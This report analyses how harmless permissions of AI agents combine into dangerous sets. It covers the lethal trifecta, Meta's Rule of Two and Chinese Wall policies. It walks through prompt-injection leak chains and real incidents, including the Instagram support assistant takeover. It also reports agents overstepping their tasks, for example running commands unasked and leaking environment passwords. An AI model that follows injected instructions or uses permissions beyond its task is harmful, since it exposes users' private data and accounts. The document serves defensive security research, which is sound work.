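| Top Secret, {A} | Covered | Not covered |
| Secret, {A, B} | Covered | Covered |
| Confidential, {A, B} | Not covered | Not covered |

A reader with a Top Secret clearance still cannot read the project B document without the project B category. The level matters too, because the reader in the last row has both categories but only a Confidential clearance, and can read neither document.

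If an analyst combines the two documents in a report, the report's label takes the higher of the two levels and all the categories, which gives Secret, {A, B}. The level is still Secret, but someone cleared for only one of the projects cannot read the report.

This rule tracks what a report contains, but it cannot account for a whole that is more sensitive than its parts, because two unclassified items would always combine into an unclassified one. The executive order therefore has a separate provision that lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the individual items do not. Someone has to notice that connection, just as someone has to put {a, b} on the company's list of forbidden combinations.

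Such a system may use only a few of the labels it allows. Sandhu describes one based on common military practice, with four levels (including Unclassified) and eight categories. These allow 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels, but the system used only 21. A company with many agents might likewise need only a few standard permission sets, which would partly answer Zheng and colleagues' worry about complexity.

For the office assistants, a similar record would be "level 5, {a}" for the mail sorter and "level 5, {a, b, c, d}" for the one that can also pay bills. The company could add grades for goal complexity or generality, which would improve on a single level and help it decide how to test the assistants and how closely to watch them. But it would still need the list, which shows that one assistant can both read private mail and send it out, which mailbox it can read, and whether a person must approve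 the message first. Scales could record all of this only if each permission and condition had its own scale, and together those scales would be equivalent to the list.

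## Why can reading and sending be dangerous together when each is harmless alone?

An office assistant that reads and sends mail can leak private letters to a stranger even though it breaks no rule and each permission works as the company intended.

### How a private letter gets out

Take an office assistant with permissions (a) and (b), whose user asks every morning for a summary of the new mail.

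1. A stranger writes to the company and includes a passage meant for the assistant, not for a human reader.
2. The assistant opens the message because it has to summarise it. Permission (a) covers this.
3. The software passes the user's request and the stranger's message to the model as one text, and the model takes the stranger's passage for part of its task.
4. The assistant looks up private correspondence, which permission (a) also covers.
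5. It sends what it found to an outside address, as permission (b) allows.

The mail server correctly allows each request because the assistant has permission to read messages and to send them, but neither permission records whose wishes the assistant is carrying out. *Scan Before You Install* (2026), a study of add-on skills for agents, found this gap in a test where an agent could read its stored conversations and send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Having both permissions did not mean the user had agreed to send the information to a recipient named in an injected instruction.

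The weak point is step 3. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) explains that a model processes an attacker's words through the same mechanism as its legitimate instructions, and that any record in its input of where a passage came from can be forged. The company could label every outside message "from a stranger", but the label would also be text, and a stranger could write a false one.

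This has happened in real products. UT Austin's teaching slides, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, cite EchoLeak, a flaw registered in 2025 that let a single email cause Microsoft Copilot to leak files.

### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that can read private information, takes in text that strangers may have written, and can send information to the outside world. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025).

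The office assistant gets all three from only two permissions, because its mailbox holds both private letters and messages from strangers. Whether an agent reads untrusted content depends on who can write to the places it reads, not on a separate permission. A company that wants its permission list to show this danger has to split permission (a) into reading mail from colleagues and reading mail from strangers.

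Even one tool can create this danger, so counting an agent's tools can miss it. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The connector could read public comments that anyone might have written, open private code, and publish proposed changes.

*When Safe Skills Collide* leaves untrusted content out of its definition of the trifecta because such content concerns how an attack arrives. It notes that some of its ten forbidden combinations contain shorter ones. Its rule against data theft already forbids combining reading files with sending data out, so the longer trifecta adds no new cases and is not a minimal unsafe set. This stricter rule also flags agents that no stranger can write to. Those agents can still leak data by mistake, though flagging them may seem excessive.

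### Removing one part

Removing any one ingredient stops this leak. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical Email-Bot that does much the same job as the office assistant.

| Part removed | How Meta would remove it | What the office assistant would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The agent handles mail only from trusted senders | Enquiries from new customers |
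| Private data | The agent works without sensitive data, for example in a test environment | Answers that draw on earlier letters |
| Free communication | The agent sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Unattended replies to strangers |

Every row in the table has a drawback. The first is less secure than it looks because a trusted customer may forward a stranger's text without reading it closely.

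An agent's task often determines which ability it has to keep. According to the UT Austin slides, an agent that reviews code from an unknown contributor has to read untrusted content to do its job. Its user can remove one of its other abilities instead, by running it where it cannot read secrets or by cutting off its network access.

Willison lists more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which people had found this kind of flaw. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the channel that could send data out, which they could do because they controlled the whole product. When a company connects a mail tool from one supplier to a database tool from another, neither supplier can notice the combination.

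Filters that try to catch malicious instructions leave all three parts in place. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reports that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 published defences, most of them in more than 90% of attempts.

### What counts as sending?

Email is the most obvious way for an agent to leak stolen information, but according to Willison, any tool that can make a web request can also leak it, even if the request only loads an image. So can a link that the agent shows its user, if the user clicks on it. Whoever runs a website can see the full address requested, including any data placed in it, so an agent meant only to read the web can also send information out.

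Even Assistant 1, which may read mail but not send it, can send information out if the program that displays its summaries loads images from outside addresses. Its permission set doesn't list this way of sending, so the company would need to turn off outside images or treat loading them as a form of permission (b).

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies this wider meaning in a policy for an example company. An agent that can read the database may not also send external email or make web requests. If a proposed permission set includes both kinds of access, software removes the email or web permission. For coding agents, the UT Austin slides count uploading code, commenting on a proposed change and publishing a software package as external communication.

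The slides also note that recovery tools restore files but not privacy, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published its Rule of Two on 31 October 2025. The name and form come from a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Under that guideline, programmers should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (*Chromium Docs*, quoted in Willison, 2025).

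Meta's version is for agents. Until research provides a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

To "change state" is to alter something, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. This addition makes the rule cover much more than data theft, which is the only harm the lethal trifecta describes.

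A session lasts as long as the model keeps the same context. A new session starts with an empty context, so a stranger's instruction from the previous one should be gone. Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session if the change blocks the path of an attack. For example, an agent could browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate with the outside, and only then open internal systems. It would have had all three properties during the session, but never all at once. The loss of outside communication has to be permanent because the web pages are still in the model's context.

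Meta works through three more hypothetical agents, each of which keeps two properties and restricts the remaining one.

| Agent | Keeps | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B: searches the web and knows the user's private details | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that trusted sources supplied, never ones it composed |
| Web research assistant | A and C: reads any site and fills in forms | The browser runs in a sandbox without saved logins, and the agent receives little private information |
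| Internal coding agent | B and C: changes systems that the company relies on | Software filters everything the agent reads by author, and people review wrongly blocked material |

A condition on an agent's actions can prevent the same harm as withholding a permission. Under the restriction on web addresses, the travel assistant can still look things up, but it cannot put private details into an address.

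If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says that the agent should not operate autonomously and needs a person's approval or another reliable check. Under this rule, an agent's permissions determine how much autonomy is acceptable. Assistant 2 breaks the rule at level 5 because it reads strangers' mail and private letters and sends mail with no one watching. The same permissions could be acceptable at level 4, but only if the user's approval condition covers outgoing mail. Meta warns that even then, a user may approve messages without checking them.

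### Does the harm need private data?

Willison praised the Rule of Two when it appeared, then updated his post with an objection. Meta's diagram labelled the overlap between untrustworthy inputs and changing state as "safe". Willison wrote that this pair "can still produce harmful results" without any access to private systems or sensitive data, and that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

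An assistant might answer emails sent to a company's public enquiries address and keep the company's public price list up to date. It sees nothing confidential, but a stranger's message could still lead it to cut every price to almost nothing.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied in a comment on the forum Hacker News, which Willison quotes in full. Ayzenberg said that the second property covers access to any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without this access may change things and communicate freely, "but not with any systems that matter" for its user's security. It might work in a tight sandbox or be isolated from live systems. Meta also changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk".

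On this reading the price list is a sensitive system, so the assistant has all three properties and breaks the rule, and Willison and Ayzenberg would reach the same verdict. The reply also fits the published wording, since property B covers "sensitive systems" as well as private data. But it makes the properties overlap. Permission (d), to approve payments, gives an agent both B and C, so the agent needs only untrustworthy input to have all three. Anyone applying the rule must first decide which systems are sensitive, and a reader who sees only the number of properties cannot check that decision.

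Taking Willison's exception literally would change the policy more. If agents were forbidden to combine untrustworthy input with changing state, the set of all three would no longer be a minimal unsafe set, because it would still be unsafe without private data. A limit of "no more than two" would then allow a forbidden pair. The new rule would also exclude the web research assistant, which Meta considers acceptable.

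The rule also allows an agent that reads only trusted material to have permissions (c) and (d) together, because such an agent has properties B and C but not A. That agent could still create and approve a wrong payment. Meta acknowledges that following the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

### When several agents share the parts

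A company could have one agent read strangers' invoices, another read supplier records, and a third make payments. Each may pass the Rule of Two, but if the first two send text to the third, a stranger's words and private data can both reach an agent that moves money. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) therefore extends the rule to teams of agents. Its check traces untrusted text and private data from agent to agent, and flags any agent that could receive both and can also change something.

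This test is less strict than Spera's test for groups, which pools all the members' permissions. Three agents that never exchange text would fail Spera's test but pass this one. To apply this test, though, a reviewer must also know which agents can pass text to which others.

In the worked example, four agents handle a company's bills. All four see private data and can act, and the team breaks the rule. In the repaired version, ordinary software extracts fixed fields from what a sender wrote, and the models read only those fields of the message. The team can still pay bills, but a stranger can no longer insert instructions for the models to read.

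### Other dangerous pairs

Reading and sending is one of several pairs of permissions that are riskier together than apart. These pairs differ in the harm they allow and in whether anyone has to intend it.

| Pair of permissions | Harm | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Read private data and send it outside | Disclosure | No |
| Create and approve a payment | Fraud | Fraud does, but a mistaken payment does not |
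| Download and execute a program | Takeover of the machine | Usually |
| Write to memory and act on it later | Delayed effect | No |
| Act and change one's own permissions | Escalation | No |

An assistant that approves its own payments is likely to repeat its own errors, so a misread figure can cost the company money even without fraud. Requiring a second agent's approval helps only if that agent looks at independent evidence, because a forged invoice that fools the first agent may also fool the second.

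A downloaded program is harmless until it runs, and an agent that runs only programs its owner has checked is fairly predictable. An agent that can both download and run programs can run a stranger's code. According to the UT Austin slides, foreign code in a newly installed package runs with the user's own privileges, so the stranger can then act on the machine without the agent. A takeover normally requires a hostile program, though an agent could install one by accident while looking for something useful. A faulty program written without malice can still do damage, but it doesn't give anyone control of the machine.

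An assistant with memory can act on information long after reading it. It might note a supplier's new bank details on Monday and use them on Friday, when the original message is no longer in view. If a stranger supplied the details, Friday's payment goes to the stranger. If the assistant copied a digit wrongly, the payment also fails to reach the supplier. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, reports on SalesBleed, a flaw in the sales software Salesforce, where a planted instruction stayed in a customer record until an employee asked the AI to process it. *ASTELD* (2026) describes how an attacker could get OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's own device, to rewrite its memory files so that the malicious behaviour survives a restart.

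Checking safety one session at a time is also less reliable when an agent has memory that lasts between sessions. An assistant could read strangers' mail in one session and private letters in the next, satisfying the Rule of Two in both, but a note saved in the first would carry a stranger's words into the second. The commentary *Agents Rule of Two* (mbgsec, 2025) concludes that "change state" probably doesn't include the agent's internal state, but that the question will be crucial for agents with lasting notes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* counts writing to persistent memory as an external action, which is safer for any agent that later rereads its notes as instructions.

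Escalation differs from the other pairs because it changes the permission set itself. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the software around the model, notes that an agent able to run commands can also change its own rules. A project can even grant itself permissions if the software accepts permission settings from the project's files. One safeguard is to apply those settings only after a person chooses to trust the folder. An agent that can grant itself any permission is dangerous without a second permission, so this power is a minimal unsafe set by itself. If the agent can only relax the conditions on permissions it already holds, the danger depends on what those permissions are.

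An agent can also gain power indirectly. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes sandboxed agents that start automated processes for testing and releasing software. Those processes may hold passwords and access rights that the agent lacks, so an agent that writes their scripts can use that access. Someone attacked the coding tool Cline through such a process. According to Willison, Cline's nightly release process could load planted material that stole the secrets needed to publish new versions. An attacker then published an altered version that installed OpenClaw but did nothing worse.

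### Harm without an attacker

Protecting an agent from manipulation by strangers does not prevent its ordinary mistakes. Goel assumes that agents are "benign but fallible", and tested one built on GPT-5.1 on tasks that needed only simple tools for reading and writing files. In four of ten runs, the agent instead used its permission to run commands, although nobody had tried to manipulate it. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the result shows why an unnecessary permission is a risk even in a trusted setting.

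A persistent agent may also try another method when the obvious one fails. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports that a coding assistant could not find its settings file during a routine code review. It instead collected all the computer's environment variables (values that programs share, often including passwords) and exposed live passwords. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) discusses agents that carry out requests in ways the user never intended, and notes that the software around the model now lets them continue without checking with the user.

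Mistakes and attacks call for different restrictions. Keeping live passwords out of the coding assistant's environment would have helped its user, while accepting mail only from trusted senders would not have.

### Instagram's support assistant

In March 2026, Meta announced that its AI support would cover all Facebook and Instagram accounts and be able to reset passwords (404 Media, *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*). Attackers used it to take over other people's Instagram accounts, reportedly including the Obama White House's. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker asked the assistant to link an account to a new email address, and the assistant then sent a password reset code to that address.

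The assistant had permission to link an email address to an account and to send a reset code to that address. A support worker needs both permissions because people do lose access to old addresses. But the address on file is also evidence of who owns the account, so an assistant that can replace the address and then rely on it has removed the ownership check.

Meta reported 20,225 affected people in a filing with the Attorney General of Maine, according to TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026). The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that the campaign lasted nearly seven weeks, and that Meta disabled the chatbot, cancelled the manipulated reset links and made affected users change their passwords. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that the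 trick did not work on accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

Meta says that the tool worked as intended and that a bug elsewhere in the code meant the email address was not properly verified. In *The Meta AI security incident shows the risk of unauthorized agentic workflows*, Vissers blames the combination of steps that each look reasonable, and recommends monitoring agents' behaviour, which the author's company sells. The two explanations are compatible. The same two permissions would have allowed ordinary account recovery if the check on the new address had worked, but because it failed, they let a stranger take an account. The assistant took requests directly from the attackers, so they did not need to hide instructions in a document.

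### Screenshots in public repositories

A second case involved reading and publishing. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that AI coding agents had placed more than 13,000 screenshots from 343 technology companies in public code repositories. The images exposed customer records and unreleased features. *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* (Fadilpašić, 2026) attributes the leak, known as PixelLeak, to agents that did not take privacy into account.

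Here the agents could take screenshots and upload files to a public repository. Both are normal in software work, where a picture of a page helps colleagues check a change. The reports describe careless agents, not instructions planted by a stranger, so a filter for prompt injection would not have addressed the problem. A permission list with only "upload files" on it would not reveal the danger either. Uploading to a private or a public repository is the same action on different resources, but only uploading to the public one publishes the picture.

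## How often do harmless permissions combine into dangerous sets?

The Instagram and screenshot incidents show that ordinary permissions can do damage together, but a few incidents are not enough to estimate how often this happens. Published rates run from about 4% to 98%, mainly because researchers have counted different things. Some counted pairs of small components and others counted whole products, and neither count measures how often an agent does harm.

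### Pairs of add-on skills

A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that a user installs so that an agent can do a particular job, such as managing a calendar. An agent can usually use all its installed skills in one session, so it has their combined permissions. *When Safe Skills Collide* used a scanner called SkillReact to examine 1,520 skills from ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw. The researchers tried to download all 5,128 entries they found, but most downloads failed, so the sample may not represent the whole registry.

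The scanner looks for eight types of permission: reading files, writing files, sending data over the network, accepting network connections, reading environment variables, starting programs, using stored credentials and inspecting the system. It then checks each skill's permissions against the ten forbidden combinations. One combination is reading files and sending data over the network. Another is accepting connections and starting programs, which could let an outsider control the machine.

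Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 possible pairs. The scanner flagged 47,075 of these pairs, or 22.25%. In 72% of the flagged pairs, the two skills together could read files and send data out. A typical pair would combine a skill that reads expense records with one that calls a web service.

### From flagged pairs to risky ones

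The 22.25% is a ceiling because the researchers designed the scanner to miss as little as possible, even if that meant many false alarms. It searches both code and descriptions for keywords, so a skill with "no API keys needed" in its description can be counted as using credentials. The researchers also had an AI model label 50 skills separately and compared its labels with the scanner's. Average agreement was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.50 for sending data out, the permission that contributes most to the total, but 0.03 for reading files.

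The researchers then audited 200 flagged cases, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two AI models gave an opinion on every case, and a person made the final decision. Only 39 cases were valid, meaning that the skills really had the permissions and the harm could plausibly follow. After weighting each combination by how often it occurred, the researchers estimate that 18.2% of the scanner's matches are valid (95% interval: 11.3% to 27.4%). The most common combination, reading files and sending data out, was valid in just 2 of its 20 cases.

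The 18.2% is the share of matches that are valid, not the share of pairs. One pair can match several forbidden combinations, and the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 matches. If all of a pair's matches are valid or invalid together, the share of risky pairs is 22.25% × 18.2% = 4.05%, or about 8,600 pairs. The true share could be lower, because a pair that can read files, use credentials and send data out matches three combinations, and the valid matches may be concentrated in such pairs. The share would be highest, at 6.78%, if every valid match belonged to a different pair.

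One person did the audit, and that person saw the AI models' opinions before deciding and upheld all 159 cases on which the models agreed. A second auditor working without those opinions might reach a different figure. The ceiling also applies only to the ten combinations on the list. None of them covers payments, so the scanner would pass an office assistant that can both create and approve payments.

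Even a 4% rate of risky pairs can matter to someone who installs many skills. If a user picked twelve skills at random from the 651, about 2.7 of their 66 pairs would be risky on average. Real users choose skills that suit their work, which could make the number higher or lower. They also choose from the whole registry, where more than half of the skills match a forbidden combination on their own. Nobody audited those matches, so it is unclear whether dangerous combinations arise more often between skills or within a single one.

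In *CompoSkill*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) scanned skills individually and removed every one the scanner flagged. Agents then formed fewer risky combinations, but at least half of the original combinations still formed.

### Joint dependencies in ordinary tasks

Spera's study of modular AI systems found joint dependencies, where a step needs two or more things at once, in 42.6% of 900 recorded agent tasks. The rate was 47.4% in the ToolBench collection and 36.5% in TaskBench. These figures could easily be mistaken for rates of danger, but they only measure how often joint dependencies occur.

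Most such dependencies may be harmless. In Spera's travel example, the agent must check the visa rules as well as the price before it books a flight, which makes the booking safer. Combining safe permission sets can create danger only through such dependencies, but the 42.6% includes them all, whether or not they are harmful. Estimating how often the combinations are dangerous would require a list of forbidden outcomes for the 900 tasks and a count of how many tasks could reach one.

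The figure means that a reviewer who considers one condition at a time would misdescribe nearly half of these tasks. Spera acknowledges that it does not show that any safety incident occurred. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in both collections, and Spera plans to repeat the count on two more collections.

### The claim that 98% of agents have all three parts

Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reported that 98 of 100 commercial and publicly available agents have the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and outbound action. It attributed the assessment to independent researchers, but the original source, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (2026), is on the website of Adversa AI, which sells security for AI agents and so has an interest in the result. Adversa AI says that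 it leads the project, with contributors and reviewers from other organisations.

Neelou and colleagues chose agents to cover ten types of product, including agents from the vendors that define each type, rather than drawing a random sample. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, the scores describe each agent's documented default configuration, so a customer who turns off web access or adds an approval condition may have a safer agent than the one in the survey. The evidence comes from public documents and existing security research, not from new attacks on the 100 agents.

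It is also unclear what the 98% share. Adversa AI's scoring rules, like Willison, make external communication the third part of the trifecta, but the passage that gives the 98% refers instead to the ability to "execute tools". An agent that runs calculations in a sandbox without network access can execute tools but cannot send anything out. The report also says some conversational agents score low because they lack one part of the trifecta, although it counts every conversational agent as having all three.

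The survey therefore supports the claim that nearly all of these well-known agents can read private data, take in strangers' text and act on it. It is weaker evidence that 98% can send data out. The 98% figure does not conflict with the 4% for pairs of skills, because a vendor designs a finished agent to read and act, while many skills do only one small job.

Neelou and colleagues also say that a single hostile document can compromise almost any agent in production, but the survey did not test this. They note in their report that confirmed attacks have mostly come through connectors, marketplaces and software packages, while attacks in which a planted instruction leads to a harmful action have occurred largely in laboratories.

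Like the office assistant's two dangerous pairs, the survey's scoring method shows the problem with adding up points. The survey gives each agent an attack-surface score between 1 and 10, a weighted sum of ten factors. Adversa AI found that this sum could be too low for an agent with all three parts of the trifecta, so it added a rule that checks for that combination directly and raises any lower score to 4.8. If 98% of agents have all three parts, however, the minimum does little to distinguish one agent from another.

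### Do models act on a dangerous request?

A permission set can make harm possible without making it likely, so *When Safe Skills Collide* also tested whether models would carry out an openly dangerous request to download a program from the internet and run it. The researchers put the text of real skills into each model's instructions and recorded the commands it issued, but not whether a program ran.

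The most carefully isolated version tested each model three times on each of three pairs of skills. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued commands for both steps in all nine trials. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. The researchers also gave the request to six models from other companies without tools, so those models could only answer in text. Three complied in all nine trials, and Qwen3.7-max complied fully in one.

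Using the same six models, the researchers then kept the request fixed and changed only the skills.

| Skills described to the model | Trials in which models complied, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| One skill from the dangerous pair | 12 |
| The other skill from the dangerous pair | 11 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 |
| The dangerous pair | 11 |

Models complied most often with no skills installed, and no more often with the dangerous pair installed than with an unrelated pair. The request and the model's disposition therefore mattered more than which skills were combined. The study does not explain why models without skills complied most. Perhaps several pages about notes and calendars made the request seem out of place, but nobody tested this.

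These experiments show that describing a dangerous pair to a model does not make it more willing to comply. They do not test whether permissions make a difference, because neither experiment varied them. The six models had no tools in any of the five conditions. In the trials with Claude models, the agent could run any command whichever skills it had, and the researchers had switched off requests for approval. If the agent had been unable to reach the network, it could not have downloaded the program, however willing the model was.

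How cautious a model is also depends on how people ask. In another set of trials, the researchers replaced the real skills with short, abstract descriptions of pairs of permissions and tested three kinds of harm. Sonnet 4.6, which had refused every time in the isolated test, issued harmful commands in 10 of 27 trials, compared with 4 of 27 for Haiku 4.5. The two tests would therefore rank the models' caution in opposite orders.

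None of the 27 trials with a hidden instruction in this set led to a harmful command. That is mildly encouraging, but the researchers used only a few fixed attacks, and the results of Nasr, Carlini and colleagues suggest that other attacks might have succeeded.

### What happens when skills work together?

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) varied which skills an agent could use. Its benchmark, SCR-Bench, runs in mock environments where researchers can see whether the agent changed something. One part has 150 cases, each with a skill that finds a target and another that can act on it, for example by changing who has access to a resource. A trial counts as harmful only if the agent acts on the target it found.

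Across nine models, harm never occurred with the finding skill alone and occurred in 1.4% of trials with the acting skill alone. When the agent had both skills and an ordinary request that did not tell it to chain them, the average harm rate rose to 33.6%. Explicitly telling the agent to use both skills raised the rate only slightly, to 35.9%.

The baselines are near zero partly by definition, since an agent with only one of the two skills cannot both find a target and act on it. The differences among models that had both skills are more informative. With the ordinary request, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4, so the 33.6% average depends heavily on the choice of models.

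A smaller comparison in *Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points the same way. The agent received only harmless tasks, and pairs of unmodified skills with complementary functions produced a harmful outcome in 17.0% of cases, compared with 3.1% for random pairs. The combination mattered here because a harmless request, unlike an openly dangerous one, doesn't tell the agent to do anything harmful, so the harm has to arise from how the agent connects the skills. Even so, complementary pairs did no harm in more than four-fifths of cases.

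### Harm from what an agent has read

The other two parts of SCR-Bench measure something different, because they change only the information the agent sees, not its power to take the harmful action. In one, an agent decides whether to install a harmful skill. Five models installed it in an average of 1.1% of trials without an endorsement and 83.9% of trials when a review skill had first endorsed the installation.

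In the other, ten models decided whether to approve risky requests in 118 cases, in areas such as finance, privacy and human resources. They approved 15.7% when the surrounding text was unrelated, 27.0% when it described a related task, and 34.0% when another skill had offered advice that stopped short of formal authorization. The rise from 15.7% to 27.0% involves no second skill, so it is not evidence that two skills are dangerous together. It does matter for a permission such as (d), to approve payments, because an office assistant may become more willing to approve a bill after reading a note that the expense appears documented, even though its permissions haven't changed.

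All three tests included the same five models. The table shows how often each model took the harmful action when it had both skills, when it had an endorsement, and when it had another skill's advice.

| Model | Acted on the target it found | Installed a harmful skill | Approved a risky request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 17.6% |
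| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% | 35.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 47.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the first test and tied for worst on the second, while GPT-5.4 did best on the third. Like permission sets, these models can't all be ranked in a single order. To give a model a single grade for caution, a company would first have to decide which of these mistakes it most wanted to avoid.

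### Can we judge an agent by its permissions alone?

A permission set determines what an agent can do, but not how likely the agent is to do it. Suppose two companies give their office assistants permissions (a) and (b), the pair that can leak private mail. If one assistant's model often connects what it reads with a harmful action and the other's rarely does, the risks may be very different even though the permission lists are identical.

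Changing the model can also change the risk, even if the permissions stay the same. In the trials with two skills and an ordinary request, Xie and colleagues recorded harm in 4.4% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 48.1% with GPT-5.5. A company that reviewed its agents only when their permissions changed would miss the effect of such an upgrade. Companies should therefore record which model each agent uses and repeat their behavioural tests when the model changes.

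Good test results are still a poor substitute for removing a permission that the agent doesn't need. They apply only to the requests that the testers tried, and the results for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5 show how much they can change in a different situation. A mail server set to block all messages to addresses outside the company blocks them however persuasive the request is. The company could check for forbidden combinations whenever someone installs a skill, and rely on the model's behaviour only for combinations that the job requires.

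Small failure rates also add up. Suppose an assistant must both read and answer mail from strangers, and each hostile message has a 1% chance of making it leak a private letter. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak after 100 hostile messages is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

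## How can software limit combinations of permissions?

A company whose assistant must both read and answer strangers' mail needs software that can block an action when the model fails. Deciding when to block an action is hard because the assistant needs both permissions for its ordinary work.

### Rules older than AI agents

Least privilege dates from the 1970s and is still the simplest protection, because a permission that nobody granted cannot become part of a combination. An assistant that only answers mail has no use for permissions (c) and (d), so the company should remove both. But least privilege doesn't remove (a) and (b), because answering mail requires both. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) adds that reviewing permissions one at a time also misses indirect power. An agent without access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access or influence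 another agent that has it.

A stricter version grants each permission only when a task requires it and withdraws it as soon as the task is done. The Frontier Model Forum lists this "adaptive least privilege" among open research questions and notes that it works poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from the inbox. Under this rule, the office assistant could summarise the morning's mail without being able to send any. But to answer a message, it would again hold both permissions at once.

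Separation of duties restricts pairs of permissions directly. In its strict form, nobody may hold both (c) and (d). In a looser form, someone may hold both but may not use them on the same payment, so Assistant 2 could create a payment for an employee to approve, and approve one that an employee had created. The payment system would have to record who created each payment and prevent the creator from approving it. The assistant's permitted actions would then depend on its past actions as well as its permission set.

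*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned a rule of this kind from the financial industry into a mathematical model. A market analyst who knows the private plans of one oil company must not advise its competitor, and in Britain the Stock Exchange's version of this rule had the force of law. The model groups files by company and competing companies into conflict classes. A new analyst may open any company's files. After opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst can no longer open Oil Company B's, but can still open Bank A's because a bank does not compete with an oil company. An analyst who started with Oil Company B would lose access to Oil Company A's files instead. To apply the rule, the computer keeps a table of which files each analyst has opened.

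Secrets can still leak through files that two analysts share. Suppose one analyst works on Oil Company A and Bank A, and another on Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies a secret from Oil Company A into the bank's files, the second can read it. Brewer and Nash therefore add that an analyst may not write to one company's files while able to read confidential files on any other company. This stops the leak but is very restrictive, because an analyst with two clients can't write to either client's files.

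The policy can also leave work that nobody is allowed to do. In another of their examples, five analysts each follow a different car maker, and all five happen to choose Oil Company A as well. None of them can then open Oil Company B's files.

Brewer and Nash argued that military clearances cannot fully express this policy. If an analyst can work for one company in each of three industries, and each industry has three companies, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible selections. A firm could turn each selection into a clearance and assign one to every analyst in advance, but the analysts would lose their freedom to choose. If an analyst had to take over a sick colleague's file, the clearance would not show which competing files the analyst had already opened. Sandhu (1992) replied in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* that labels can enforce the policy if the system distinguishes people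 from the programs that run for them.

Brewer and Nash apply the wall to the person rather than to each program, since someone could otherwise open competing files through two programs. Unlike a human analyst, an agent without saved notes remembers nothing from earlier sessions, so applying the wall to each session separately may be enough.

### From phone apps to add-on skills

Smartphones brought dangerous combinations to people who had no security department to review them. An early Android app listed the permissions it wanted at installation, and the user could accept the whole list or do without the app. In *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification* (2009), Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel described Kirin, a tool that compared this list with nine rules before installing the app. One rule concerned a single permission, the power to put other apps into debugging mode. Most of the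 others concerned combinations, such as these:

| Permissions that one app could not hold together | Harm the rule was meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Detect phone calls, record sound and use the internet | Eavesdropping on calls |
| Read the phone's location, use the internet and start whenever the phone starts | Constant tracking |
| Receive text messages and alter stored ones | Hiding or falsifying incoming messages |

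Enck and colleagues ran the rules on 311 of the most popular apps in Android's official store. They found five that implemented dangerous functions. Another five held dangerous permissions but, judging by their descriptions, had a reasonable need for them. The rules therefore raised some false alarms, but few enough for a person to review each one.

The scanner for agent skills in *When Safe Skills Collide* flagged a far larger share, partly because it had to infer each skill's permissions from keywords. Kirin could use each Android app's permission list, which was reliable because an app could not use a permission missing from it. The software around an agent could make a skill's declarations just as reliable by refusing any tool call that the skill had not declared.

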